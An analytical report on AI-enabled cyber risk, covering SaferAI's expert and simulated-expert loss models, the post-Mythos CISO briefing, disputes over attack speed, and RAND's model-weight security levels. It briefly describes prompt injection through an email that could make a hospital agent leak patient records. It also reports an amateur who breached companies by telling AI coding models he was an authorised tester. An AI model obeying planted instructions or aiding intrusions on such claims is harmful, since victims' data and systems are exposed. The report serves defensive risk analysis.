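For the estimates with AI, SaferAI ran a Delphi study, as the Queensland and MIT researchers had done. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters then led an online workshop in which the experts challenged one another's reasoning, and everyone gave a second, final set of estimates.

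The nine people estimated only the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, because even one scenario took a lot of work. Each person had to estimate ten factors at five levels of ability, or 50 sets of numbers, and Murray and colleagues say that a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

The experts often disagreed more about the criminal business than about AI. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, since a newcomer also needs a reputation and a supplier. LockBit, once the leading ransomware supplier, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be any good at extorting money. Their estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, and the spread in the quantity estimates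 widened as the benchmark tasks got harder.

Some answers were not careful. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently without considering that figure, and another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of ability. With only nine experts, a few such answers can noticeably change the result.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used AI in place of the experts. It prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A single human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values. The ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, shows how they differed:

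| | Simulated experts compared with people |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of attack steps | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Numbers of gangs and attempts, and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total loss | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread of opinion | Narrower |
| Effect of harder benchmark tasks | Sometimes lower estimates, which the instructions ruled out |

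The close match on probabilities offers limited reassurance, because probabilities have an upper limit. A step that already succeeds 80 percent of the time can improve by at most a quarter, which leaves little room for estimates to differ. The simulated experts and the people diverged widely on estimates that had no upper limit. The simulated experts' narrower spread is also weak evidence of a real consensus, because all five personas came from the same model.

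### Combining the estimates

The team connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends on it. The benchmark results are at the top, with arrows to the factors they influence. The attack steps form a chain, and the probability of a successful attack is the steps' probabilities multiplied together, each given that the previous step succeeded and given the benchmark result. Where an attacker can try two methods and needs only one to work, the network calculates the chance of success as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For two independent methods with chances of 40 and 30 percent, this gives 58 percent.

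Several factors depend on the same benchmark, so a more capable AI can improve many parts of an attack at once. But the network does not link the success rate to the number of attackers, though better odds would probably attract more criminals.

The team used Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. It first fitted a probability curve to each of an expert's estimates, making values near the best guess more likely than extreme ones. It then picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's curves and calculated the yearly loss. The team repeated this 100,000 times for the ransomware results with AI. Using a single expert's values in each calculation matters because someone who expects AI to help with one step may well expect it to help with others.

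The curves for gangs, attempts and damage can be lopsided, and a long upper tail can raise the mean well above the most likely value. Each curve's mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If there could be as few as 1 gang or as many as 40, and 10 is most likely, the mean is 13.5.

### The same gang with AI

The published figures for the ransomware scenario with AI come from the simulated experts. The table shows their most likely values for the best AI of late 2025 and for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks the team selected from both benchmarks.

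| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine steps succeed | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
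| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly loss, by simple multiplication | $102 million | About $245 million | About $550 million |

The last three rows for AI apply the paper's simple multiplication to the simulated experts' values. Four steps keep their original probabilities because the team sought no new estimates for steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. No single factor changes greatly, but together the changes more than double the loss at the 2025 level and multiply it by more than five at the highest level.

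This arithmetic shows how the model works and is not a forecast. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values from several experts and factors is statistically unsound, so they used sampling instead. For the best AI of 2025, sampling gave a most likely yearly loss of $103 million, with 90 percent of the results between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher, whereas the $102 million for gangs without AI is a product of best guesses, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

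The range is more informative than either number. Its upper end is about 200 times its lower end, and it comes from simulated experts, whose estimates were less uncertain than people's. For an AI that solves the hardest tasks, the peak was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 raised the expected loss. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to research targets and write personalised emails. Losses rose again at the highest level of AI ability. In the scenario where attackers sabotage a major electricity company, the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that an AI able to solve every task in the benchmark probably could.

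The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, where the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI model. In the example with a mean of 13.5 gangs, lowering the highest value from 40 to 15 cuts the mean to 9.3, even though the best guess is still 10. The finding that AI raises the expected loss in only seven scenarios may therefore partly reflect how a language model expresses uncertainty.

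Across all the scenarios, AI improved attackers' chances most in three tactics: Execution, Impact and Initial Access. The detailed results also put gaining higher privileges and spreading through a network among the tactics where AI helped most. This is not a reliable ranking for a security team's own network, because the effects varied by scenario. In the ransomware example, the chance of encrypting the files barely changed, and in some other scenarios AI appeared to lower the chance of getting in. None of the four main factors drove the increase in every scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure.

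Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the risk models can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. That is reasonable within the ransomware scenario, where nine people also gave estimates. Comparisons between scenarios are much weaker, because eight of the scenarios depend on estimates from one language model.

The case for publishing such rough figures comes from nuclear power. SaferAI's plain-language summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that the first large study of reactor accidents to use probabilities, in 1975, drew intense criticism, and that the American nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island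 followed that pattern. Explicit numbers also let critics identify the assumption they reject, such as the doubtful count of attempts per gang. The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike reactor parts, change their behaviour when they learn what is profitable.

### Defenders who respond, and attackers who adapt

The models assume that defences stay as they are. The team considered this acceptable because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) find that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. More than half of respondents to IST's cybersecurity questions also expected AI to favour attackers. But defenders would still respond, even if slowly. Over a year of rising losses, companies would buy better protection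 and software makers would use AI to find their own flaws.

A reader who commented on SaferAI's summary made this objection in detail. The number of attacks could soar if they become very profitable. If losses mount, defenders will spend more and the easiest victims will disappear. These effects could change the total far more than a better estimate of any single step. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. The researchers could add links between the factors, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

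The same reader questioned whether to divide a risk into parts at all. He thought it would be more accurate to describe the AI to experts and ask what yearly damage they expect, because they would then allow for defenders' reactions. He also argued that if experts agree on the small questions but disagree on the total, they must disagree about the risk model, and that the organisers' choice of model hides this disagreement. The researchers replied that experts had found narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may each imagine a different attack. They cited older research that favours breaking a question down, but acknowledged that it might not apply here.

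Neither side has tested its claim on AI-assisted attacks. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them. An estimate of the total may be more accurate, but a security team also needs to know which step to block.

The models also assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI, with no working safeguards. SaferAI justified this assumption by noting that people could still get around the safeguards on frontier models. The assumption inflates the estimate of added loss for any AI whose safeguards stop some criminals. Other factors lower the estimates, including the simulated experts' caution and the use of BountyBench scores that were already out of date, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

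### When AI outgrows the benchmark

Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, is no longer useful for measuring progress. In 2024 the best model solved 12.5 percent of its tasks. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving all of them on the first attempt, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026). For the factors that depend on Cybench, AI reached the level of ability that SaferAI treated as hypothetical in December 2025 within six months.

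In the ransomware scenario, a perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, adds little to the estimated loss. If the Cybench factors move to their highest level and the others stay at their 2025 values, simple multiplication raises the yearly loss from about $245 million to about $265 million. Nearly all of the remaining rise to $550 million depends on BountyBench, which tests AI on real software flaws and is used to estimate how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how easily they get in. A perfect Cybench score does not show that an AI has reached the top level on BountyBench.

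The larger problem is that the models cannot distinguish between AI systems that have all reached the top score. For this reason, SaferAI's rules for choosing benchmarks exclude those that the best systems have nearly completed. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, describes an example in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed the gap.

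Switching to harder puzzles would help only for a while. Early benchmarks tested isolated tasks, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that such tests no longer capture how frontier systems behave in realistic settings. SaferAI's researchers say they are working to add other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents. But experts would have to estimate again, for each new measure, how its results translate into gangs, break-ins and dollar losses.

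### An average year and a terrible one

Expected annual loss is an average, so it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster. Suppose an attack on a country's power supply would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, almost the same as for the ten ransomware gangs without AI. The gangs' victims would suffer about 128 separate losses a year of less than a million dollars each. The power attack most likely wouldn't happen for decades, but if it did, it would cause more damage than most countries could easily absorb. A government would prepare for these two risks very differently.

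The billion-dollar figures in the ransomware results are totals across many ordinary crimes, so they do not describe a catastrophe under California's law, which requires a single incident. The scenario of sabotage against a major electricity company is much closer to that definition, because about a million customers lose power and the attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses. The models express all harm in money, so they do not count deaths separately.

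The sampling does not solve this problem because it measures how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The upper figure of $1.75 billion is therefore not an estimate of the loss in the worst year out of twenty. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses matter most, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. The ransomware model also treats each attack as a separate event with its own victim, so it leaves out cases where one flaw in widely used software exposes thousands of companies at once.

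*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises existing AI thresholds for describing intolerable outcomes without a reliable way to measure them. It proposes Bayesian networks, which analysts can update as evidence arrives, and tries them on AI-assisted phishing. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), presents this work and SaferAI's as the two main approaches in a field with few publications. Murray and colleagues suggest that, for catastrophic risk, the probability that harm exceeds a given amount is more useful than the average harm. A regulator who wanted to keep the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident below 1 percent could use that probability directly, but could not derive it from an expected loss of $100 million.

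## An emergency briefing for security chiefs after Claude Mythos Preview

Loss models like SaferAI's are slow to build, but in April 2026 a much larger group of practitioners assessed a new danger over one weekend. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Most security chiefs had to decide how to respond without being able to try the model.

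Cloud Security Alliance's *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026) was a free briefing for chief information security officers (CISOs). The alliance, a non-profit, published it on 14 April with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff; the AI security conference [un]prompted; and the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The SANS Institute (2026) said that more than 60 named contributors produced the briefing and more than 250 CISOs reviewed it. The lead author, Gadi Evron, who runs the security company Knostic, said the group took three days "because CISOs needed it now, not when it was perfect". One of his two co-authors, Rob T. Lee, later objected to AI researchers briefing senators on the dangers. Contributors included a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, a former national cyber director and Google's CISO.

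The names of the 250 reviewers gave the briefing authority, but their reviews should not be counted as 250 independent judgements. Unlike the experts in a Delphi study, they started from someone else's conclusion, and they had little time over a weekend to check the evidence behind it.

### Where the evidence came from

The briefing cites a test of how well two Anthropic models could exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

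The 181 successes are successful attempts, not different flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws in its next version. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, according to a footnote in Anthropic's report, so these exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. The comparison is still good evidence of a large jump in ability, because the researchers re-ran the same experiment. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that did escape the sandboxes of a browser and the operating system.

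SANS also said the model had found "thousands" of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these reviews to the remaining reports. Anthropic sends its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Fewer than 1 percent of the flaws had been fully patched, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details and outsiders could not check them. The best-known example, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over.

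The briefing places Mythos Preview at the end of a series of AI results:

| Date | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An autonomous system topped the US ranking of HackerOne, a marketplace for reporting flaws | XBOW, the system's vendor |
| August 2025 | AI systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours | A competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency |
| November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to attack about 30 targets | Anthropic |
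| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software | Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | An AI-based attack gained an administrator's powers in eight minutes | Sysdig, a security vendor |
| Early 2026 | Reports of flaws in the Linux kernel rose from two to ten a week | The kernel's maintainers |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview wrote 181 working Firefox exploits | Anthropic |

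Five of the seven items come from companies that sell AI models or security products. That does not make them false, and Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased exploits so that it could later prove it had them. Nearly all the items measure what AI can do, and only the Chinese campaign and the eight-minute attack concern intruders. The companies that reported those two profit from concern about AI attacks.

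### The Zero Day Clock

The briefing cited the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of Sysdig, as evidence that attackers were already moving faster. SANS reported that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation had fallen from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026, although the clock gives the 2.3-year figure for 2018. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists Evron and Google's Heather Adkins, who both contributed to the briefing, among the clock's backers, so the statistic and the briefing do not come from separate groups.

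For each flaw that attackers are known to have used, the clock subtracts the date of publication in the US vulnerability database from the first recorded date of exploitation. It then drops the most extreme 5 percent at each end and averages the rest. An audit in May 2026, reported in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, gave these results, among others:

| Year of the flaw | Flaws counted | Median days | Average days | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
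|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026, to May | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

Part of this fall is an artefact of when the attacks were counted. Attackers have had eight years to use a flaw from 2018, while a flaw from 2026 could enter the May figures only if someone attacked it within a few months. Suppose that every year produces four flaws, which attackers first use after 0, 30, 400 and 1,500 days. The average for 2018 is about 483 days. If the 2026 flaws are disclosed in January and counted in May, attackers have used only the first two, so the average is 15 days even though attackers have not sped up. A fair comparison would count only attacks within, say, four months of disclosure for every year.

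The early figures can also be too high. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws opened in November 2021, and the clock uses the date a flaw entered the catalogue as its date of exploitation. A flaw disclosed in mid-2018 and dated this way appears to have taken more than three years to be exploited, even if criminals used it within a week. The clock fills some of these gaps with dates from a database of exploit code, but published code isn't the same as an attack.

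jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) makes that last criticism and adds that the official database often records the wrong disclosure date. Its author works on VulnDB, a commercial rival to the clock's sources, and so has an interest in the matter. He reports that the clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024 where VulnDB had 89. He likes the project but thinks the chart mostly shows skewed data, and concedes that he can't prove it without the raw records.

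The 2026 average is also unstable. It was 1.6 days in March and nine hours in the briefing, then 2.4 days in the May audit, which counted only 44 flaws. Tom's Hardware repeats the clock's forecast that the average will reach one hour in 2027 and eventually one minute. That forecast extends a curve fitted to these averages.

Attackers have probably become somewhat faster, even after correcting for these faults. StackHawk, a security vendor that defends the trend, cites separate Google research in which attackers exploited 12 percent of already-disclosed flaws within a day of the patch and 56 percent within a month. But the clock covers only the roughly 1.5 percent of published flaws that attackers are known to have used, so an average of less than a day does not mean that the typical new flaw will be attacked that quickly. If half of the exploited flaws are attacked by the day of disclosure,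 faster patching comes too late for the first victims, who need defences that work after a break-in.

Later tests gave better support to the briefing's related claim that every patch is a blueprint for an exploit, because AI can compare the old and new code to find what changed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code. In eight cases it built a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that work that once took weeks now took hours. Anthropic's publicly available models also built some exploits when the researchers turned off the models' safeguards. An attacker would already need some access to the computer to use the Windows exploits, but a company that waits a month to install such patches takes a greater risk than it did a year earlier.

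### A register, eleven actions and ten questions

The briefing turns this evidence into documents that a CISO could use within days. The first is a draft risk register with 13 entries. Five are rated critical, seven high and one medium, according to ai-era.pages.dev's summary of the briefing, *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”*. Because 12 of the 13 are rated critical or high, the ratings give little help to a team that can fix only three.

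Each entry has codes from four outside frameworks, so staff can look up safeguards they may already have. Two are OWASP's top-ten lists, one for language models and one for agents. The third is MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. The fourth is version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security work into six functions, from governance to recovery.

"Accelerated Threat Exploitation", rated critical, is the risk that an exploit arrives before the patch does. In the earlier hospital example, if faster exploits raised a ransomware attempt's chance of success from 25 to 40 percent, the expected annual loss would rise from $332,000 to about $531,000. The relevant work would fall mainly under NIST's "identify" function, which includes tracking the hospital's weaknesses, and its "protect" function, which includes maintaining software. The CISO would own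 the risk and might require staff to patch internet-facing systems within 48 hours.

"Unmanaged AI Agent Attack Surface", also critical, concerns the organisation's own AI. A hospital administrator might connect an agent to email and the appointments system without telling anyone. An outsider could then try to make the agent send out patient records by planting instructions in an email. OWASP's list for agents is the most useful reference because it covers hijacked goals and misused tools, which a patching policy would not address. The response would start with an inventory of agents and the passwords each one holds.

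A third critical entry, "Insufficient AI Automation Capabilities", treats failing to adopt AI as just as dangerous as adopting it carelessly. That is defensible, since a team that reads every alert by hand may be overwhelmed. But the entry describes a missing safeguard rather than something that could happen to the hospital, and companies such as Evron's sell products that would let the hospital remove it from the register.

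Each of the 11 priority actions should start this week, this month, in the next 90 days or in the next six months. The first is to point AI agents at the organisation's own code this week, before any new governance is in place. According to the ai-era.pages.dev summary, the tools named for this include products from Anthropic and OpenAI and a free one from Knostic. The last is to set up, within 12 months, a permanent "vulnerability operations" team that would use AI to find and repair flaws in all the organisation's software. The briefing also includes older advice to divide the network into sections, restrict outgoing traffic, replace exposed passwords and use logins that resist phishing.

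Some of the briefing's advice conflicts. It recommends faster patching, but also waiting before installing some updates in case an attacker has tampered with them at the supplier. Both precautions are sound, but an organisation can't apply both to the same patch. The briefing acknowledges this and leaves each organisation to set its own policy.

The briefing's ten diagnostic questions will probably stay useful longest, because most don't depend on any claim about Mythos Preview. They cover, for instance, whether the security team can order changes or only advise, whether the organisation has identified its most valuable systems, and how long its fastest security change of the past year took. If that change took nine days, a plan to patch within 24 hours is unrealistic.

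The final document, a short section for the board of directors, argues that once AI can find flaws cheaply, courts and regulators will expect more of companies that fail to look for them. SANS supported this by noting that the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. But an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

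### From a danger to society to a maintenance schedule

The original concern was that one model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, which nearly every organisation relies on. A CISO can do nothing about that directly, but has to deal with more patches, the hours needed to install them and the time that systems will be offline.

Suppose the hospital installs 40 urgent patches a month and each takes three hours of staff time. If the number of patches rose fivefold, as reports to the Linux maintainers did, the work would grow from 120 hours a month to 600, enough to need roughly three more full-time employees. Every restart of the admissions system also interrupts care. The briefing advises CISOs to plan for burnout and ask for more staff.

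This translation gives someone a budget and a deadline, which a survey's 33 percent chance of losing control does not. But the hospital's register still leaves out the harm to everyone else when one flaw affects thousands of organisations. It also leaves out the decision about who should have access to such a model, because Anthropic makes that decision and the CISO can only react. The translation also misses the people served by organisations without a CISO, such as the small water utilities that worried IST's respondents. The briefing recommends that poorer organisations join groups that share warnings, but these warnings are of limited use to a utility with nobody to act on them.

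Security vendors found the translation useful. Zscaler offered customers a paper matching its technologies to all 11 actions. The Cloud Security Alliance advertised membership and support at $9,000 on its own website, under the words "Prepare for machine-speed cybersecurity".

### The case against "machine speed"

In September 2026 Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, attacked that slogan in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). He disputes both that AI is making attackers dramatically faster and that only AI can stop them. He argues that automated attacks have been routine for decades and that most criminals see no reason to build AI tools when they can rent better ones from other criminals.

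Hutchins's main evidence is "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another or to gain higher privileges. The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Hutchins also cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three attempts out of ten. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He calculates that, at $2,500 to $12,500 an attempt, each success cost about $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

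His argument about defence is stronger, because it holds whether or not AI is behind the attacks. Suppose an AI tool recognises an intrusion instantly but the company takes 30 minutes to cut the intruder off. The average attacker needs only 29 minutes, so the attack would still succeed. Companies often take days, because the team that sees the alert has no authority to disconnect a machine. Hutchins recommends three measures that don't need generative AI: automatically disconnecting a machine when it triggers a type of alert that is almost never false, giving every computer a different administrator password, and storing login secrets where an intruder can't read them.

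Hutchins also has a commercial interest. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) identifies him as principal threat researcher at Expel, which monitors its customers' networks for attacks and competes with companies that sell AI replacements for human analysts.

In reply, flyingpenguin's blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts all the advice but rejects much of the evidence. It points out that Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses the same report's figure of an 89 percent rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. Hutchins also relies on his private view of criminals' systems, which no reader can inspect. The blogger argues that the price of Mythos Preview is irrelevant because criminals can't buy it, and that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reproduced some of its best-known discoveries. These reproductions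 are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone reproducing a discovery already knows that there is something to find.

The blogger's best evidence is a set of session logs that OALABS published in June. They record an amateur in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least 14 companies, mostly by typing short requests and claiming to be an authorised tester. Expel's researchers had said in the spring that unskilled attackers who use AI get poor results. This case shows that a novice with a consumer subscription can breach real networks, though it does not show how common such attackers are.

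Hutchins's figure for the simulated network was also out of date by September. SafeBreach (2026) reported in June that a newer version of Mythos completed the attack six times out of ten. At the same price per attempt, that halves his figure for the cost per success, to between about $4,200 and $21,000.

The two sides partly measure different things. Breakout time starts once an intruder is inside, while the briefing focuses on how quickly attackers can find a way in. Hutchins could be right that AI has had little effect on breakout time but wrong to call the speed of finding a way in a distraction. He argues that an intruder who uses a zero-day must still cross a network the company controls, which is true of most ransomware attacks. That is less reassuring when the valuable data is on the internet-facing server itself.

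### What happened by September

The briefing correctly predicted a sustained rise in disclosed flaws. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June. Attacks had not risen comparably, although an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI-enabled attacks to grow. The briefing also predicted that rival frontier models would match Mythos Preview's offensive abilities within months. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on the simulated network.

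Faster patching may have limited attacks, or attackers may have adopted AI more slowly than the briefing expected. The Zero Day Clock cannot show which explanation is right because it measures how soon attackers first use a flaw, not how many organisations they hit. One of its sources also draws on data from decoy servers, so a flaw could count as exploited within days without a single known victim.

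A rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. If one urgent patch in 200 disabled an important hospital system, 40 patches a month would cause two or three failures a year, and 200 a month would cause 12. More careful testing could prevent some of these failures, but it would take time that the briefing urged CISOs to cut.

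## Rating how hard it is to steal a frontier model

Restricting access to a model such as Claude Mythos Preview works only while nobody steals its weights, because a thief could run a copy that the developer can't monitor or control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that anyone who obtains the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, grades how hard it would be to steal a frontier model's weights. It focuses on the weights because they contain the result of all the expensive work. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of the training. By 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably a second,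 in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, two were experts on insider threats, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. In total, about two-thirds were security specialists, a far larger share than in IST's survey. The company staff knew which defences were practical, but they were also helping to design a scale that others would use to judge their employers.

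The team listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten second copy. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, spying on isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and bribing or pressuring staff. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several vouched for cases that remain secret, which readers cannot check.

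Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each of five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). SaferAI's loss models use the same grades. Each score reflects how likely one operation using that method is to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops. The final scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

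A score covers a single operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88 percent.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker.

| Grade and level | Attackers the level should stop | Examples of added safeguards |
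|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins, records of who accessed what |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
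| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| OC5, SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

A safeguard generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them. Each level also includes the safeguards of the levels below it. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network defences is still easy to steal from if its building is poorly guarded.

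The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore least reliable for these most capable attackers. RAND suspects the scale underestimates them, because many of its national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

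### What level 4 costs

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. The company has to assume that such an agency knows of software flaws nobody else has found and may already be inside the company's network.

One SL4 safeguard, the hardware limit on outgoing data, relies on the large size of frontier models. If the weights take up two terabytes, an intruder who controls the server that holds them could copy them out in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware allows only one megabyte per second, copying takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

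The same limit also restricts customers. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 English words, so a server limited to one megabyte a second could send answers to about 3,400 people at 50 words a second each. A popular service would need many such servers, and an intruder who controlled 100 of them could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in under six hours. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to normal work.

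Researchers' work would also become less convenient. At SL4 they can't bring unauthorised devices to work, and they can install only approved software. The company audits the code inside its hardware, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and lets the security team refuse to compromise when other departments object. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a model can't be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict, since most researchers need to use the weights without reading or copying them in full.

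### How AI companies use the scale

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies whose safety policies cover the security of model weights, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refer to RAND's levels by number. They recommend the following security for the whole industry once a model reaches a given ability:

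| What the model can do | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest skills or resources make weapons of mass harm | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 |
| Make severe cyberattacks considerably easier | SL2+ | No separate level |
| Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 | Roughly SL4, if progress doubles |
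| Do the work of AI research teams | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

"SL2+" is Google's own addition. It combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, the kind of attackers RAND assigns to SL3.

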